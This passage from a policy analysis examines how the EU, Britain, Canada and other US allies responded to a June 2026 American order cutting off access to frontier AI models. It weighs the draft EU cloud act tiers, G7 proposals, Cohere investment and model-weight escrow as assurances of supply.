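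France was among the loudest sceptics. Tao (2026), in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Euronews report that France saw the partnership as an attempt to "colonize Europe". According to Reiners, France dropped its objections after informal guarantees that the EU would not have to copy American export controls on chips, for example on ASML's machines. Europe thus obtained an assurance in June about what its firms may sell, but Viola did not get his first request, which was guaranteed access to advanced American chips and models.

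The Commission says the declaration is a political statement with no legal force, so it doesn't oblige Europe to buy American technology or the United States to supply it. In his early 2026 essay *Forging a Pax Silica*, Leicht expected roughly this kind of bargain, in which allies provide something the United States needs and take a close part in American technology in return. He accepts that it gives them "less unconditional assurance" than an alliance based on shared values. By that logic, an ally's access depends on the value of its contribution, so the Netherlands, the home of ASML, would have more secure access than Greece.

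### A European cloud law that is still a draft

The European Commission proposed the EU's main legal measure, the Cloud and AI Development Act, on 3 June, nine days before the order, as part of a package on "technological sovereignty". That day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of the package, warned against letting any outsider hold a "kill switch" over essential European services, according to Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026). The shutdown then gave the proposal far more prominence, as the law firm William Fry observes in *EU's Data Sovereignty Response To US AI Bans* (2026).

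The draft would require every public body to assess the risks before buying cloud services and then choose a provider at one of four levels of assurance. William Fry, the German article *Cloud* (2026) and Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) report the Commission's estimates of how much public-sector demand would fall at each level.

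| Level | What the provider must show | Expected share of public-sector demand | Could an American-controlled provider qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It keeps infrastructure and customer data in the EU | 70% | Yes, the large ones mostly could already |
| 2 | The people and equipment running the service are in the EU, and foreign governments can't interrupt it | 20% | Perhaps, with legal and technical guarantees |
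| 3 | Its owners are in the EU and its staff meet citizenship rules | 9% | Only if the Commission recognises it |
| 4 | It controls its whole software supply chain, without foreign interference | 1% | No |

Most public services could therefore keep using providers that Washington can order to stop. Level 1 covers where data is held, but a nearby data centre doesn't protect customers when the developer withdraws the model, as happened in June. Protection against a cut-off begins at level 2, where a provider controlled from outside the EU would have to guarantee continuity of service and avoid exposure to foreign sanctions and trade controls.

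An American company probably can't honestly give that guarantee, because it can't exempt itself from American law. Either auditors will read the requirement loosely, or American firms will have to let a separate European company run the service. Tech Times judged the next level up out of reach for American companies, while the law firm writing on Mondaq thinks some of their separately governed European clouds might reach it.

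The European Parliament has begun to tighten the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. On 11 November its two lead negotiators, Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot, presented a draft report that criticised "sovereignty washing" and asked for accredited auditors and one standard across the EU, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). Their amendments would also apply to private companies in critical sectors such as energy and health. techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* explains that the duty would cover only a company's critical activities, not its ordinary office systems. A privately owned hospital in Lyon might then need a higher level for its ward software but not for its payroll software.

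Parliament has yet to adopt this as its position, and the member states still have to agree. The Mondaq article gives late 2027 as the target for adoption. The act will not protect European hospitals before then.

### What the EU has bought and what it has announced

The Commission has already used its own purchasing to favour European suppliers. In April, before the order, it awarded its cloud contracts to four groups of mostly European companies after assessing them on eight sovereignty criteria. According to the German article, European providers hold only about 13% of the EU cloud market, against roughly 70% for Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

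On 30 July the European Commission opened a formal call for "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for which it hopes to raise €20 billion from the EU, member states and private investors, according to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026). It had announced the plan in February 2025 as a way to train frontier models. The call was still open in November.

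By then the Commission's aims had changed. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, told Parliament in her annual speech on 16 September that Europe did not have to develop frontier technology itself to gain the most value from it. She wants European computing capacity, mainly for national security, and specialised models built on industrial data. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's envoy for industrial AI, has also argued for putting less effort into frontier models.

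That policy makes sense as protection against a sudden loss of access, because data centres in Europe could run an open-weight model during an outage. It does little to protect Europe from being limited to weaker versions of American models, since Europe would have no frontier model of its own to compare with them. The draft act also doesn't restrict who may build the new data centres, and the European Pirate Party warns that the act could strengthen the large American companies.

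### The G7 scheme that stayed an idea

G7 leaders met in the French resort of Evian three days after the shutdown. Three diplomatic sources told Reuters that delegates at the opening dinner asked Lutnick about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* reports that the partners could have been countries or companies. If France were a partner, its government might decide which hospitals and banks to include, whereas Washington would keep choosing companies one by one if only companies qualified.

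On 17 June, the last day of the summit, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said he expected progress on broadening access within weeks. He argued that wider access was in Washington's own interest because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment, Japan Today reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Von der Leyen was more conciliatory. She praised American efforts to make developers act responsibly and said both sides gained if Europe used the best models, because their financial systems were connected.

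The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that, in their joint statement, the leaders told finance officials, regulators and security experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. Lutnick then decided himself to restore access, first for a list of mainly American institutions and then for everyone. That removed the immediate reason for a scheme but left allies without agreed criteria for future restrictions. In October, Reiners could report only that the governments had discussed the idea.

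At ministerial meetings in September and October, France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, proposed a senior G7 group to test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. The group would have given allied officials their own evidence the next time Washington called a model dangerous, though it would not have guaranteed anyone access. According to UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), which relays Politico Europe, every G7 member except the United States was ready to sign a statement. American officials wanted to finish their own assessment first. A White House official called the plan vague and said it risked needless bureaucracy.

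On 20 October, France published a summary in its own name as the G7's president for the year. Not all the other members had approved it. Le Hénanff planned to try again in December.

### Britain's early access to models

Britain, unlike most allies, has had regular access to American models before release. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them under voluntary arrangements with the developers. In September it became clear that this access also depends on the White House.

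The Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them, Politico reported. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes a senior American official who said this "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The official said the US government wanted time to secure American systems first. An unnamed official had given a similar reason for part of the June order.

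Anthropic did not give AISI Claude Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of American organisations. Its announcement, quoted by the Greek news site Enikos, said the company was working with the government to include more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. American testers may have finished with Astra sooner, or officials may have applied their policy unevenly. AISI has since published tests of a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the request did not end the institute's access entirely.

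Even full access for testers would not give British users any assurance of supply, as they found in June. Testing gives ministers a better idea of what a model can do and how bad a jailbreak is, which could help them argue for an exemption. But they would be relying on information that developers supply voluntarily, and a developer that cooperates with AISI now risks annoying the White House.

A British government spokesperson replied mildly that no country could tackle these risks alone and that Britain would keep working with the United States. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the same week that AI would be central to Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies next year.

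### Canada buys into Cohere

On 29 October Prime Minister Mark Carney announced that Canada would invest up to C$1.6 billion (about €1 billion) in Cohere, a Toronto company that builds models for businesses and governments. He said Canada would not wait for AI's future to be "decided somewhere else". Boursorama's *IA* (2026), an AFP report, quotes him as worried that a few companies in a few countries hold the most powerful models, and discusses the investment alongside the June order.

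The Canadian government had already offered Cohere up to C$240 million for computing in 2024. The new investment of up to C$1.6 billion is almost seven times as large and is part of a planned C$7 billion funding round. According to BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E*, the state-owned Canada Development Investment Corporation will pay the money in stages as Cohere meets milestones. Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere* lists the conditions, which include keeping the headquarters in Canada, creating at least 1,000 technical jobs there and committing C$1.7 billion to computing infrastructure by 2030.

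The headquarters condition does the most to protect continuity of supply. It keeps the company that controls the models under Canadian law, so the US government could not cut off access to them with a letter to an American developer. But any American chips that Cohere uses abroad remain subject to American rules, and Nvidia is among the investors.

Cohere is also in the final stages of merging with the German developer Aleph Alpha, and Carney called the partnership an example of what Canada and Europe could build together. On 30 October the EU and Canada launched an "Alliance for the Future". Canada and the European Union's *Joint Statement* (2026) promises joint work on "trusted and sovereign cloud and compute infrastructure", and on data, models and software. Most of that is intention, but The Brussels Times' *Canada–EU pact targets resilience in supply chains, digital trade and LNG* reports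 a more definite step: Canada will join EuroHPC, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers. Von der Leyen offered Canadian researchers, companies and start-ups the use of the machines.

The EU and Canada had already signed a memorandum on AI in December 2025, according to *EU–Canada Digital Partnership Council*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. They expanded their partnership after June, and a senior EU official said the new alliance could later include Japan, South Korea and Australia, according to The Straits Times' *EU, Canada to ‘withstand shocks together’ with new alliance*.

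### Asia, the Gulf and the countries facing chip licences

India, Japan, South Korea, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had signed the Pax Silica declaration by the time the EU did. India's interest in reliable access to foreign AI also predates the order. In February 2026, India hosted an international AI summit where Prime Minister Narendra Modi focused on equal access and economic growth. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* concluded that countries like India need assured access to AI but must also manage the risks of depending on other countries for it.

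South Korea's government programme to build national models was already under way when the order came. Saudi Arabia is working with Cohere through HUMAIN, an AI company owned by its sovereign wealth fund. When Carney visited in July, the two companies announced that HUMAIN would set aside at least 50 megawatts of computing capacity for Cohere's next models and that they would develop Arabic-language models together. They expect the capacity to be running by the end of 2027. If they deliver, Saudi Arabia will have helped build models with a partner that is neither American nor Chinese, but the announcement was only a plan, and both companies have an interest in making it sound large.

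The November chip rule put five countries under new licence requirements, including Singapore, even though it is a member of Pax Silica. Israel is also a signatory, but according to Holland & Knight, Israeli chip designers can't qualify for "authorized" status and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. The US gave the Emirates more lenient terms, consistent with its earlier promise to keep supplying them with chips on conditions it sets.

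The formal way for these governments to object is to comment on the rule by 19 January 2027. In the meantime, a chip supplier has to find out whether any of a data centre's customers have Chinese or other restricted owners. If the data centre's operator can't or won't say, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a restricted use. A ministry in Kuala Lumpur that builds its own data centre to become more independent would have to accept those questions from its chip supplier.

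### What each assurance would be worth

Governments and companies have five main ways to secure access to a model. They offer very different protection against an American order.

| Assurance | Nearest example | What a US order could still override | What the user might keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political promise | Washington's promise of chips to the Emirates | All of it | Grounds for a diplomatic complaint |
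| Treaty or trade clause | None known for American models | Access, on security grounds | Notice, consultation or compensation |
| Contract term on continuity | Level 2 of the EU's draft cloud act | Service from the American provider | Money, or a substitute the contract names |
| Model on local servers | An open-weight model on a hospital's own machines | New chips and American support; for a closed American model, also the right to use it | A working copy |
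| Weights held in escrow | Microsoft's copy of its code in Switzerland | The deposit of the weights and their release | A working copy, if the holder defied the order |

A **political promise** is the quickest option to obtain but also the easiest to break. The EU did not get one covering AI models. Such a promise would be more useful if it named the conditions for losing access. Arrangements that rest on goodwill are weak, as Britain found when a request from one White House office was enough to delay its own.

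A **treaty or trade clause** would be harder to ignore, but trade agreements usually let a government set aside its obligations when it considers that necessary for its security, and security was the reason Lutnick gave in June. Congress can also override a treaty in American courts by passing a later statute. A clause could still require notice and talks, or let an ally withdraw trade concessions equal in value to what it had lost. The EU and Canada have agreed on the substance of a digital trade agreement covering areas such as data flows, but it would bind only them. A Canadian promise not to cut off Cohere's European customers would be fairly valuable because Washington couldn't revoke it, though Washington could still restrict the chips Cohere uses.

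A contract can't require an American provider to violate a US government order. The buyer can still negotiate refunds, help with moving its data, and a commitment to challenge an order in court, which Anthropic did not do in June. The most useful term would guarantee a substitute that the seller controls. If the hospital in Lyon bought an American model through a French hosting company, the contract could require that company to switch the hospital to a tested open-weight model within a day. The company could do this whatever happened to Anthropic, as long as it already had the weights and enough chips.

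Running a model on local servers protects a user from an American cutoff only if the user or a non-American company controls the machines. A ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own machines would lose nothing on the day the US government ordered a cutoff. A closed American model might also keep working there, but using it could violate the order.

In **escrow**, a neutral agent holds something valuable and hands it over only when agreed events occur. Software buyers have long used it for source code, in case a supplier goes bankrupt. For AI, the agent would hold a model's weights and release them if the developer stopped serving the customer. But American export law applies most clearly to exporting weights, so BIS could forbid the deposit from the start. Even if the copy were already in Zurich, handing it to a ministry in Berlin would be a re-export, which the June letter also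 covered. An agent that released the weights despite the restrictions could face American penalties.

American officials would have good reason to resist, since each extra copy of a model like Mythos 5 would give thieves another chance to steal it. Developers would hesitate to leave their most valuable asset with an outsider. An older model would be easier to agree on, but it might be no better than a free open-weight one. The customer would also need the developer's software, enough chips and staff who had practised running the model. The agent would need a new deposit with each version.

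Unlike a promise or a contract, escrow can put the files abroad, where Washington can forbid their release but can't physically prevent it. If a European government held the copy, it would have to decide during a crisis whether keeping its hospitals or power grid supplied was worth an open breach with the United States.
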